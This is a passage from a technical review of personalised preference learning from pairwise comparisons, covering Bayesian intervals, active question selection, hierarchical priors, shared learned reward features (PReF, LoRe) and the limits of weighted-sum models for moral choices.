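Shen and colleagues also checked whether the intervals were calibrated. They drew weights and temperatures from the prior, generated choices from the model and counted how often the 90 per cent intervals for w/τ contained the true values. They did so 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 choices and 89.2 per cent after 25. Bootstrap intervals, which refit maximum likelihood weights to resampled choices, contained the true values only 53.1 and 61.6 per cent of the time.

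This is weaker evidence than it looks. When the true weights really come from the prior, correctly computed Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average with any amount of data, including none. Intervals taken from the prior alone covered 89.8 and 89.9 per cent in the same simulations and were slightly narrower. So the test shows that the sampler works, but not that 25 choices determined the weights with any precision. So few choices could hardly do that, because 29 weights that sum to one leave 28 independent directions to learn, and 10 choices can bear directly on at most 10 of them.

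The intervals covered the true weights much less often when the prior was wrong. When the fitted prior had twice the correct concentration, and so favoured weights more equal than the true ones, coverage fell to between 71 and 77 per cent, even with up to 100 choices. When three rewards carried nearly all the weight, coverage fell as low as 81 per cent. These averages can hide the worst misses, because an interval for one of the many tiny weights is easy to get right. One remedy would be to learn the prior from other people's weights.

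The only human in the study was one of the researchers, who judged captions in two roles. In one, they chose simple sentences for a children's picture book. In the other, they edited a photography magazine that values fine prose. The method built one model for each role, after 100 choices for the picture book and 89 for the magazine. The same person then compared the models on new images without knowing which was which.

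| Role | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | equal mixture | 44 | 8 | 48 |
| Magazine | equal mixture | 84 | 7 | 9 |
| Picture book | magazine model | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Magazine | picture-book model | 93 | 3 | 4 |

The reversal in the last two rows is striking, but the judge was acting out instructions and knew the hypothesis. A person with mixed or half-formed tastes would probably produce less lopsided results.

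### Choosing the next question

A posterior also makes it possible to choose questions well. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so most methods choose one question, wait for the answer, update the posterior and choose again.

An early criterion, volume removal, selects the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most of the remaining range of weights. In practice it favours pairs for which the two answers are equally probable, averaged over the posterior. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing a person two identical options is an optimal question under this criterion, because each answer has probability one half, even though neither carries any information. They argue that the method worked in earlier studies only because the search for the best question settled on other, more useful ones. Even then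 it tended to produce near-ties. For example, if a robot's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method would have the owner choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Expected information gain fixes this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. Let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures in bits how unpredictable a yes-or-no answer is. It equals 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. For a pair with feature difference d,

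gain = h(average of σ(w·d)) − average of h(σ(w·d))

with both averages taken over the posterior. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would waver whatever their weights are. The best question is one that the person can answer easily and the program can't predict.

If the posterior is roughly a bell curve, the gain depends only on the mean and variance of the score gap. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses this approximation to choose which vibration patterns a person should compare next, with Thurstone's bell curve in place of σ. The table shows the logistic version for Ana after her five answers. Her weight on brevity has mean 1.18 and standard deviation 0.73, and her weight on warmth still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

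| How the two answers differ | Average probability of picking the briefer or warmer one | Volume-removal score | Information gain, in bits | Standard deviation of the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| one unit of brevity | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| one unit of warmth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1 |
| three units of warmth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 |

Volume removal gives the useless first question the same score as the excellent last one. Information gain ranks the last one far higher, because most people who care about warmth at all would find a three-unit difference easy to judge. It also ranks both warmth questions above another question about brevity.

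Tests with people support choosing questions by information gain rather than volume removal. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, about simulated driving, a simulated tossing task or a real robot arm. The estimated weights improved significantly faster with information gain on every task. In the simulations, this faster improvement came partly from fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

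Choosing questions greedily can gather less information than the best possible series of questions, but by Bıyık and colleagues' bound, a greedy series about three times as long yields at least 95 per cent as much. They also derive a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty in bits from each question's information gain and stops when no question has a positive balance. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, a system would ask Ana either question about warmth but not the one about brevity.

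PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the last column of the table instead. It seeks the pair with the most uncertain score gap, measured by √(dᵀQ⁻¹d), where Q is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation. The best direction for d is the one in which the data constrain the weights least. PReF then has a language model write two answers that lie on opposite sides along that direction, so it isn't limited to existing pairs. With 15 questions chosen this way, it predicted new users' preferences as well as with more than 40 random ones. Language models had generated at least part of the preferences in that experiment, and a later test with 28 volunteers did not compare ways of choosing questions.

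The criterion is quick to compute, but it ignores how predictable the answer is. If Ana's score gap is 10 give or take 1, she will almost certainly pick the first option, and the question is wasted. If the gap is 0 give or take 1, her answer is hard to predict, and the question is useful. PReF's criterion gives both questions the same value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists this kind of posterior variance among the common criteria, alongside information gain, and cautions that methods built on classical experimental design often rely on local approximations to the reward model. The Laplace approximation is one of these, and it is least reliable when the user has given only a few answers, which is also when the choice of question matters most. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies design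 theory to the same linear scores when the person picks a favourite from several options instead of two.

Learning about every weight may be the wrong aim. If a system can only vary the length of its answers, the best question in the table gives it no information it can use. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses clinicians' comparisons to determine how to weigh a treatment's outcomes. It scores each question by how much information the answer should give about the treatment's effect for a particular kind of patient, rather than about the weights in general. In a related approach for new users, one version of the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about a user's other, unasked preferences.

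### When random questions do as well or better

Choosing questions this way relies on the model more than fitting it does, because errors in the model also affect which data are collected. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who break the model's assumptions. Most had linear weights on 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. The study tested three ways of choosing questions: by a Bayesian information measure, by closeness to the current boundary between the two answers, and at random. Each method then fitted a linear model to the answers. The table compares the Bayesian method with random choice by how well the fitted models predicted 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated people.

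| What the simulated person did | Bayesian selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| kept the same weights, with noise in each answer | better, even with heavy noise |
| drew slightly different weights for every answer | about the same in most cases |
| changed weights once, with 5 features | recovered, and was usually ahead within 10 to 20 more questions |
| changed weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | often the same or worse up to the fiftieth question |
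| followed a small decision tree, with few features | the same or worse |
| combined a few pairs of features | better after 30 questions |
| relied on many features the program couldn't see | little difference |

The harm comes mainly from drift, not noise. In the first row, the noise averages out and good questions still help. The program uses earlier answers to choose each new question, so if those answers reflect weights the person has since abandoned, it keeps asking about distinctions that no longer matter. Random questions avoid this because they don't depend on earlier answers. Where the model has the wrong form, even perfect questions lead only to the best linear approximation, and random questions get about as close to it.

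These conditions are realistic for moral choices. Keswani and colleagues point out that in the kidney-allocation data of Boerstler and colleagues, many participants' weights shifted between daily sessions, and on some repeated pairs people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time. People may also work out what they think during the first few questions. One remedy is to discard the earliest answers or count recent ones more heavily, but that requires knowing in advance that a person's preferences will settle. The simulations can't show how often real people's preferences change enough to cancel the benefit of choosing questions, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which participants answer both chosen and random questions.

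Selecting questions based on earlier answers causes another problem when the model is wrong. It doesn't bias the posterior if the model is right, but otherwise the best-fitting weights depend on which pairs the person saw, as Shen and colleagues note, so a different selection rule would lead to different weights even with unlimited answers. Accuracy on the selected pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy in use, because the program picked them for being hard to predict. A system that selects its questions should therefore include some random pairs and keep them out of the fitting. This leaves a few fewer answers for fitting, but without the random pairs there is no fair measure of how well the weights predict the person's ordinary choices.

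## How can other people's choices help to model one person?

So far, every estimate of Ana's weight on brevity has started from zero. Ridge regression pulled the weight towards zero, and the Bayesian prior was a bell curve centred on zero. Neither used other people's choices. A service that has recorded thousands of people's choices can estimate her weight better from the same five answers. It can learn which weights are common and start Ana's estimate there, and it can also learn which features are worth including in the model.

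Market researchers faced a shortage of data per person early, because survey respondents get tired. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, put the limit at about 15 to 20 answers per person in a conjoint survey, and note that purchase histories longer than 20 observations are rare in most product categories. Twenty observations are far too few for the usual large-sample formulas, which may need as many as 1,000 observations per parameter to become accurate for a choice model (Rossi and Allenby 2003, *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*).

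### Sharing a prior

Suppose that people's weights on brevity follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². That curve can serve as the prior for each new person. If μ = 2 and τ² = 1, the quantity to maximise after Ana's five unanimous choices is

5 log σ(w) − (w − 2)²/2

Setting the slope of the log posterior to zero gives 5(1 − σ(w)) = w − 2, so w ≈ 2.41, compared with 1.18 under the prior centred on zero. The predicted probability that Ana picks the shorter answer rises from 0.76 to 0.92, because the prior now reflects other people's choices, and most of them also pick the shorter answer.

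Statisticians call the pull towards the population mean shrinkage, and it weakens as τ² increases. Ana's estimated weight is 2.13 if people hardly differ (τ² = 0.25) and 2.97 if τ² = 4. As τ² grows without limit, the pull disappears and her estimate tends to infinity, which is the maximum likelihood result.

Dora picks the longer answer four times out of five. Her choices alone would give a weight of −1.39 and a probability of 0.20 of picking the shorter answer. The table shows how quickly the estimate approaches these values under two priors, both with τ² = 1.

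| Choices Dora has made | Weight, prior mean 0 | Weight, prior mean 2 | Probability of the shorter answer, prior mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.68 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 10 | −0.90 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 20 | −1.08 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 100 | −1.31 | −1.20 | 0.23 |

After five choices, the model with the borrowed prior still predicts that Dora will pick the shorter answer, although she has rejected it four times. The prior counts for about as much as six of her choices, so it hardly matters after 100.

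Whether this is a mistake depends on the population. If the bell curve is right, only about one person in 3,000 has a weight as low as −1.39, so someone who picks four long answers out of five is more likely to be an ordinary person whose choices happened to be unusual. If people like Dora are more common than the curve implies, the model will misjudge all of them at first. A shared prior improves predictions on average but makes them worse for people far from the average.

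### Estimating the population's mean and spread

The spread τ² can be estimated even when each person has answered only five questions, because it affects how many people make the same choice every time. If everybody picks the shorter answer with probability 0.8, about 33 per cent of people will pick it all five times. If half of them pick it with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but about 44 per cent will pick it all five times. With only one answer per person to the same question, the two populations would look identical.

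Mixed logit, the economists' version of the method, uses this information through the likelihood

L(μ, τ²) = Πᵤ ∫ Πᵢ σ(w·dᵤᵢ) N(w; μ, τ²) dw

Here u runs over people, i runs over each person's choices, and N is the bell curve. The integral averages the probability of one person's whole series of answers over all the weights that person might have. Software usually approximates it by drawing many weights from the curve, then adjusts μ and τ² to raise L. CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide to an R package, presents this as more appealing than fitting each person separately, since analysts seldom have enough choices per person for that. The fitted curve describes the population. To estimate Ana's own weights, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to her choices, using the fitted curve as the prior. *Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2012) covers this step.

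Hierarchical Bayes also puts priors on μ and τ², and samples them jointly with each person's weights. A common scheme alternates between drawing each person's weights given the current μ and τ², and drawing μ and τ² given everybody's weights. Ana's interval then reflects the uncertainty about the population. Rossi and Allenby point out that procedures that estimate some parameters first and then treat them as known have trouble accounting for that uncertainty, which can make decisions overconfident.

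A third approach avoids sampling. Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, turn the problem into a single minimisation. In a simplified form, with ℓᵤ for person u's log-likelihood, it is

minimise −Σᵤ ℓᵤ(wᵤ) + (λ/2) Σᵤ (wᵤ − m)²

over everybody's weights and the common centre m. The best m for given weights is their average. Every term is convex, as in the fit for one person. The paper notes that hierarchical Bayes also shrinks people towards a mean, but by an amount that depends partly on the priors the analyst sets for μ and τ². The two methods therefore shrink by different amounts and differ in accuracy.

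The penalty strength λ corresponds to 1/τ², and the program cannot find it by maximising the joint posterior over μ, τ² and everybody's weights. Under a flat prior on τ², the posterior would grow without limit if everyone had the same weight and τ² shrank to zero, because the bell curve would become infinitely high. Mixed logit avoids this problem by averaging over weights, and an analyst using the convex method can choose λ by cross-validation on everybody's choices.

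### What a bell curve adds, and what it hides

With several features, μ becomes a list of means and τ² becomes a matrix that also describes how the weights vary together. Suppose the mean weight on warmth is 0.5 with a variance of 1, and the weights on brevity and warmth have a correlation of −0.6, so people who like brevity more than average tend to like warmth less. Ana's weight on brevity is 0.41 above the mean, so her weight on warmth is estimated as 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.25. Ridge regression would have left her weight on warmth at zero, because none of the five pairs she saw differed in warmth.

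This inference depends on how well the prior matches the distribution of weights in the population. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017) argues that the distribution of consumers' preferences often has several peaks, perhaps because people belong to a few distinct segments and also vary within them, and presents a method that allows for such segments. Suppose half the population has a weight of 2 on brevity and the other half has −2. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance makes indifference the most common taste, although nobody is indifferent. If Ana chooses the shorter answer once, a prior with this shape leads to an estimate of 1.04 for her weight. A prior with the two real peaks gives her an 88 per cent probability of belonging to the group that likes brevity, and 98 per cent after a second such choice. A prior with the right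 shape therefore speeds up learning about both Ana and Dora, provided the data include enough people like each of them to estimate that shape.

### Sharing features

A better prior can't help with a feature that nobody has measured. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to learn missing features from one person's choices alone. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons of simulated driving. For each driver, the researchers trained a small neural network with about 600 parameters on 70 of the answers to learn one extra feature, and used the other 30 to select the best training runs. Adding that feature to four hand-designed ones improved predictions on 75 further comparisons for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent.

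The network in that study described the situation on the road by only four numbers. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of words, and 70 choices could hardly teach a network which of their countless properties matter to someone. Many people's choices together can. Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, arrived at the same design at about the same time:

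1. Collect comparisons from many people, with a label on each that shows who made it.
2. Have a network turn each answer x into d numbers, φ(x), and give each person u a list of d weights, wᵤ. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is σ(wᵤ·(φ(A) − φ(B))).
3. Adjust the network and everybody's weights together until the predictions fit the choices.
4. Freeze the network. When a newcomer has judged a few pairs, compute the feature differences for those pairs and fit only the newcomer's d weights.

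The last step is ordinary logistic regression, so all the methods from the earlier sections apply to it. Barreto and colleagues call their system a reward-feature model, and the other two groups call theirs PReF and LoRe.

The network can learn its features without having them specified in advance because people's disagreements have a pattern. On the three pairs in the first table about Ana and Ben, Ana's score gaps were 0.7, 1.2 and −0.5, and Ben's were −0.9, −1.5 and 0.6. In both lists the first number is the sum of the other two. The same is true for anyone whose choices depend only on brevity and warmth, so two of a new person's gaps are enough to work out the third. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair, d features can reproduce all the gaps if and only if the table has a rank of at most d, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. Training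 looks for features that come close to this on real choices, which are noisy and fill only a small part of the table.

The three systems differ in what they train and which weights they allow:

| | Reward-feature model | PReF | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | a language model with 2 billion parameters, all trained | a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a linear output layer | a linear layer on 4,096 numbers from a frozen reward model |
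| Starting point | the language model's existing parameters | patterns extracted from the table of choices | the frozen reward model |
| Weights | any sign | any sign, with a ridge penalty | non-negative, summing to one |

The LoRe column describes the version that Bose and colleagues tested. They also suggest replacing the linear layer with a small neural network, or lightly retraining the earlier layers of the reward model. Their training objective averages over each person's choices before summing across people, so someone with 1,000 choices influences the features no more than someone with ten.

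Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with users simulated by language models. They estimated that training a separate reward model for each user would take about 25 times as many answers per user to reach the same accuracy as PReF.

### Why joint training is difficult

Fitting weights to fixed features is a convex problem, but fitting the features at the same time makes it non-convex, because predictions depend on the product of the two. Take one person, one pair and one feature, and let f be the difference in that feature between the chosen and rejected options. The loss, −log σ(wf), is 0.018 both at w = 2, f = 2 and at w = −2, f = −2, since both products are 4. At the midpoint, where w and f are both zero, the loss is 0.69, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The slope there is also zero in every direction, so a program that follows the slope would never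 move from that point.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that training with many people and features depended heavily on the starting values. PReF therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, whose result doesn't depend on starting values. The program records the choices as ones and zeros in the table of people and pairs, and the decomposition finds the d patterns whose weighted sums come closest to the table in squared error. Because ones and zeros only roughly approximate probabilities, the program uses the result only as a first guess at the features and weights, and then maximises the likelihood. When the researchers replaced this first guess with random numbers, accuracy varied much more across ten training runs with different random seeds, particularly for new users.

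The method needs several people to have judged the same pairs, because otherwise patterns across people don't appear in the table. PRISM, a collection of conversations that about 1,500 people from many countries had with language models, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add 50 simulated judgments for each prompt before they could use it. They call the learning problem ill-posed without overlap, and name a large dataset of real overlapping judgments as a goal for future work.

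### Learned features have no fixed meaning

Even perfect training leaves the features partly undetermined. Suppose a network has learned brevity and warmth, and Ana's weights are (1.2, −0.5). Another network might learn "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth" instead. With weights of (0.35, 0.85) on these, Ana gets the same score for every answer as before:

0.35(b + h) + 0.85(b − h) = 1.2b − 0.5h

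where b is brevity and h is warmth. Ben's weights change from (−1.5, 0.6) to (−0.45, −1.05), also without changing any score. No amount of choice data can tell the two networks apart. In general, the features φ can become Rφ for any invertible matrix R, as long as each person's weights w become (R⁻¹)ᵀw.

Ana's first weight was 1.2 under one description and 0.35 under the other, so a single weight on a learned feature can't be interpreted by itself. Weights from two separate training runs aren't comparable either. Lasso is also no longer justified, because it favours weights of zero, and whether a person's weights are zero depends on the description. Somebody who cares only about brevity has weights of (1.2, 0) in the first description and (0.6, 0.6) in the second.

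Each person's score for each answer stays fixed. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore interpret only whole directions, meaning a person's features and weights multiplied together. When they need separate axes, they use the main directions in which people differ from the average, which don't depend on R. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly sorted the learned features into principal components and had GPT-4 name each one after seeing the answers that scored highest and lowest. Some of the names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits that the researchers had given their simulated users, which is encouraging, although there were only seven kinds of trait to find.

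The same freedom also makes training less stable, because features can double while weights halve without changing any prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the features or the weights grow very large, which hurt later performance, so PReF puts a ridge penalty on the users' weights. Removing the penalty made results less consistent between runs. The penalty cannot fix the scale alone, because enlarging the features allows the weights, and therefore the penalty, to become arbitrarily small. Something must also limit the features. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the product of features and weights, which is the same for every R.

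### How many features, and may their weights be negative?

More features can describe more kinds of disagreement, but each one adds a weight to estimate from a newcomer's few answers. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the system may in effect become a separate model for every rater, leaving nothing shared to help model a newcomer. PReF improved little beyond six features, and the singular values of the table of choices, which measure how much each successive pattern contributes, flattened out at about the same number. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using the point where they flatten to choose the number of features without training many networks.

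The answer also depends on whether weights can be negative. Suppose a system's only feature is brevity, and Ana needs a positive weight on it while Ben needs a negative one. If weights can't be negative, the closest the model can get to Ben's preference is a weight of zero, which treats him as indifferent to brevity. LoRe requires non-negative weights that sum to one, so with one feature everyone has a weight of 1 and the model can't distinguish people.

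Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated users who had opposing tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 50.9 per cent of held-out choices, which is no better than guessing. Their own method, which allows weights of either sign, predicted 89.0 per cent. With a second feature, LoRe predicted 88.8 per cent. The second feature can be the reverse of the first. For example, a weight of a on brevity and b on its opposite gives a net weight of a − b on brevity, which can be positive, negative or zero.

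Non-negative weights can express the same preferences as signed weights with only one extra feature in total, rather than two features for every signed one. For instance, three arrows spaced evenly around a circle can be combined with non-negative weights to point in any direction on a flat surface. The restriction therefore matters little when a network learns the features and can add one more. It matters more when a designer has fixed what each feature measures. Katz and colleagues, for example, allowed only non-negative weights on features such as staying in lane and avoiding collisions, which is reasonable as long as no driver wants the opposite.

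### An experiment with 13 hidden properties

Barreto and colleagues tested whether a network could discover features and then adapt to new people. Each of their simulated people liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, including its length, its share of adverbs, its amount of alliteration, and its number of synonyms of words in the prompt. Every like or dislike was equally strong, so 8,192 different people were possible. In the main setting, 60 raters judged about 61,000 pairs of answers in total, and each rater had a 70 per cent chance of liking any given property. The network was given only the answers, the choices and the rater labels, and it learned 32 features from them.

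The researchers then froze the network and fitted weights for 500 new people drawn in the same way. The table gives the accuracy on pairs not used in training.

| Choices from each new person | Accuracy, per cent | 99 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 | 52.6–57.0 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 58.4–59.5 |
| 10 | 70.5 | 68.7–72.4 |
| 30 | 76.6 | 68.7–84.5 |
| 90 | 79.0 | 77.3–80.7 |

Most of the improvement came by the tenth choice. The interval at 30 choices is so wide that the gain between 10 and 30 is uncertain. Five choices were unlikely to be enough, because five yes-or-no answers carry at most 5 bits of information and a list of 13 likes and dislikes drawn with these odds contains about 11.5 bits.

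Accuracy stayed well below 100 per cent even with 90 choices, although the simulated people never made a mistake. Some of the error must come from features the network failed to learn or learned imperfectly. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of raters from 20 to 100.

Next, the researchers tested whether the network had to be trained with labels showing which rater had made each choice. They trained an ordinary reward model on the same choices without the labels, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to ten choices from each newcomer. The adapted model did no better than the unadapted one, while the reward-feature model predicted about 70 per cent of choices.

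This is probably because opposing tastes cancel out in pooled choices, as they did for the two pork tasters, so training a network on them does little to make it represent the properties people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling raters apart cannot capture the variety in the population. But the ordinary model also had 1,024 final-layer weights to fit from ten choices, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model. Part of its failure may come from having too many weights rather than the wrong features.

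The simulation by Eldagla and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used a frozen reward model trained without distinguishing between people. By fitting a direction in the model's internal numbers for each simulated user, they predicted 91 per cent of those users' choices. The task was easier because the simulated tastes were themselves directions among those numbers. Still, a network trained this way can retain information about people's disagreements. LoRe relies on this when it uses many people's choices to find a few useful directions among 4,096 frozen numbers.

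Shared features also helped when the newcomers' tastes differed from the raters'. In another run, Barreto and colleagues fixed the newcomers' chance of liking each property at 65 per cent and varied the raters' chance. The mismatch lowered the accuracy of both systems, but the ordinary model's accuracy fell much more. The ordinary model learns an average taste, which is useful only for people near that average, whereas a feature such as length is useful for anyone who cares about length, whether they prefer more or less of it.

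They also used the fitted weights to choose the best of up to 40 answers to each prompt. The simulated users preferred the reward-feature model's selection to the ordinary model's, and did so more often as the number of answers grew. In a less artificial test, existing reward models trained on human judgments stood in for the users. The researchers left out each reward model in turn to serve as the newcomer, and removed pairs on which nearly all of the models agreed. After 50 choices, the reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases.

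### Using both kinds of help

Shared features may not be enough when a newcomer has made only five choices, at which point the reward-feature model was right 58.9 per cent of the time. A rough calculation, which treats the 13 properties as independent and equally variable, suggests that assuming a newcomer likes all of them would be right about 64 per cent of the time, because most people like most of them. A newcomer's weights should therefore start at the population average and move away from it only as evidence arrives, as they do with a shared prior.

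Eldagla and colleagues build this into the model. They write each person's weights as a population part plus a personal deviation,

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

with separate penalties on the two. The penalty on δᵤ acts like a bell curve around w̄, now applied to learned features. Setting every δᵤ to zero gives a single model for everybody, so the analyst can measure directly how much the personal part contributes.

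In simulation, personal directions predicted 91 per cent of choices, while a single direction for everybody predicted 52 per cent. However, across several versions of the simulation, only about half of the fitted directions were closer to their own user's true direction than to anyone else's. With comparisons from real people, fitting a newcomer's deviation to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and even with up to 50 choices, fitting the deviation never gave higher accuracy than using the population part alone.

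Meta-learning is another way to share a starting point. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these methods, which train a model so that a few small adjustments will fit it to a new person. The paper's own method, also called PerSPL, keeps LoRe's features and non-negative weights, and adds answers that nobody has judged. It first estimates a person's weights from their few real choices, then marks the added answers that the person would very probably like or dislike, and trains on these guesses together with the real choices.

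To do this, PerSPL has to compare answers to different prompts, but pairwise choices don't fix the zero point of each prompt's scores. It therefore adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each judged pair towards zero. In tests on two sets of simulated newcomers, its accuracy was 95.5 and 71.2 per cent, compared with 94.0 and 70.1 for LoRe. The gains are small, as one might expect, since the extra labels are the model's own predictions, not new answers from the person.

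## When does a weighted sum of features misdescribe how a person chooses?

Every method so far scores an option by a weighted sum of its features. But people often say that something matters to them only up to a point, or only if something else is true, or that a single consideration decided their choice. Whether a weighted sum can still describe such choices depends on what the features are.

### Linear in the weights, but not in the attributes

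Call the raw facts about an option its attributes, such as a patient's number of dependents. A feature can be any number computed from them. The score is then

w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

where each φ is a formula chosen in advance. This is linear in the weights whatever the formulas are, so fitting the weights is still a convex problem, and penalties and priors work as before. The score is linear in the attributes only if every feature is simply an attribute.

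| What the person does | Feature that captures it |
|---|---|
| cares whether a patient has dependents, but not how many | 1 if there are any dependents, otherwise 0 |
| cares less about each extra year of life than about the one before | the logarithm of the years gained |
| considers years gained only for patients without dependents | the years gained if there are no dependents, otherwise 0 |

Suppose patients have zero, one or two dependents, and someone gives any patient with dependents a 2-point advantage over a patient with none, regardless of how many they have. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a single weight to the number of dependents. If the patients are otherwise alike and the three possible pairs of different numbers are equally common, the best-fitting weight is about 0.9 points per dependent.

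| Pair | Probability that the person picks the patient with more dependents | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| one dependent against none | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| two against none | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| two against one | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Held-out accuracy would not reveal the error, because the model picks the right favourite in the first two pairs and no model can do better than chance on the third. But the error can make the model pick the wrong favourite when the patients also differ in another attribute. Suppose each decade of life gained is worth 0.5 points, and the patient with two dependents would gain one decade less than the patient with one. The person picks the patient with two dependents 38 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 60 per cent. The error grows for patients unlike those in the data. The model gives a patient with six dependents a lead of 4.5 points over a patient with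 one, equivalent to nine extra decades of life, while the person sees no difference between them.

Adding the feature "any dependents" removes the error completely, but the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With four attributes that take three values each, the plain model has four weights. It has eight if every value gets its own score, 32 if every pair of attributes can also interact, and 80 if each of the 81 possible patients gets a separate score. New features also overlap with old ones. If zero, one and two dependents are equally common, "any dependents" has a correlation of 0.87 with the number of dependents, so estimating either weight to a given precision takes about four times as many comparisons as it would if the model included only that feature.

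### The rules that people report

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The interviewees first said which attributes of a patient should count. They then talked through three pairs of patients described by years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers designed the first pair so that two attributes the interviewee had called relevant favoured different patients. They took the other two pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where participants had often changed their answers to those pairs.

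Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute. The table lists the main rules. "Added features" means features computed from one patient at a time, as in the formula above.

| Reported rule | Interviewees | Can fixed weights on the attributes imitate it? | Do added features help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any dependents versus none | 3 | roughly | yes, completely |
| ignore small differences | 7 | roughly | not completely |
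| give each patient points for their advantages | 4 | yes, if each attribute has only two values | depends on how the person awards points |
| decide by one prominent attribute | 8 | over a limited range, if it is always the same one | not if it changes from pair to pair |
| count dependents only if they or the patient are young | 2 | no | yes, with an interaction |

Simple counting gives a patient one point for being ahead on an attribute, however large the lead is. When attributes have two possible values, every lead is the same size, so a weighted sum with equal weights gives the same result. With three values, a weighted sum gives a lead of two twice the credit of a lead of one, so it can misdescribe the choices of a person who simply counts.

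Keswani and colleagues argue that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions because thresholds violate additivity and conditions violate the independence of the weights. Both objections apply to models that are linear in the attributes, and the analyst can address them by adding features. But the thresholds and conditions differ between people, so the analyst has to find the right features for each person as well as the weights, which is harder.

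Some of the interviewees' reports could also come from people who choose by a weighted sum with fixed weights. One interviewee claimed to put more weight on the waiting list when the patients were similar in other ways. Another thought the pros and cons of two patients cancelled out, and so went by the waiting list. Under fixed weights, the waiting list contributes the same number of points in every pair, but it settles the choice more often when the other attributes nearly cancel out.

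When the researchers showed the interviewees five decision strategies, many chose "assign weights to the features and add them up" as closest to their own, although they could say only which weights were larger. The interviews don't show whether people actually chose this way, because each person explained just three choices and nobody tested whether the reported rules predicted any others. Some interviewees also confused the strategy they used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

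### Putting one attribute first

A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. A weighted sum with steeply decreasing weights can reproduce this rule, even though the rule never lets an advantage on a lesser attribute make up for a disadvantage on the first. For example, if four attributes are each scored 0, 1 or 2, the weights 27, 9, 3 and 1 always give the higher total to the option the rule would choose, since a lead of one on the first attribute is worth 27 points and the other three can add up to at most 26.

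This works only within that range. If the second attribute could run from 0 to 4, a lead of four on it would be worth 36 points and would outweigh a lead of one on the first. If the attributes can take any value, no finite weights can reproduce the rule, because the slightest lead on the first attribute has to outweigh every possible lead on the second. Regularisation also makes the rule harder to fit. A ridge penalty is 729 times as large for a weight of 27 as for a weight of 1, so the fitted weights will usually be less steep than the rule requires.

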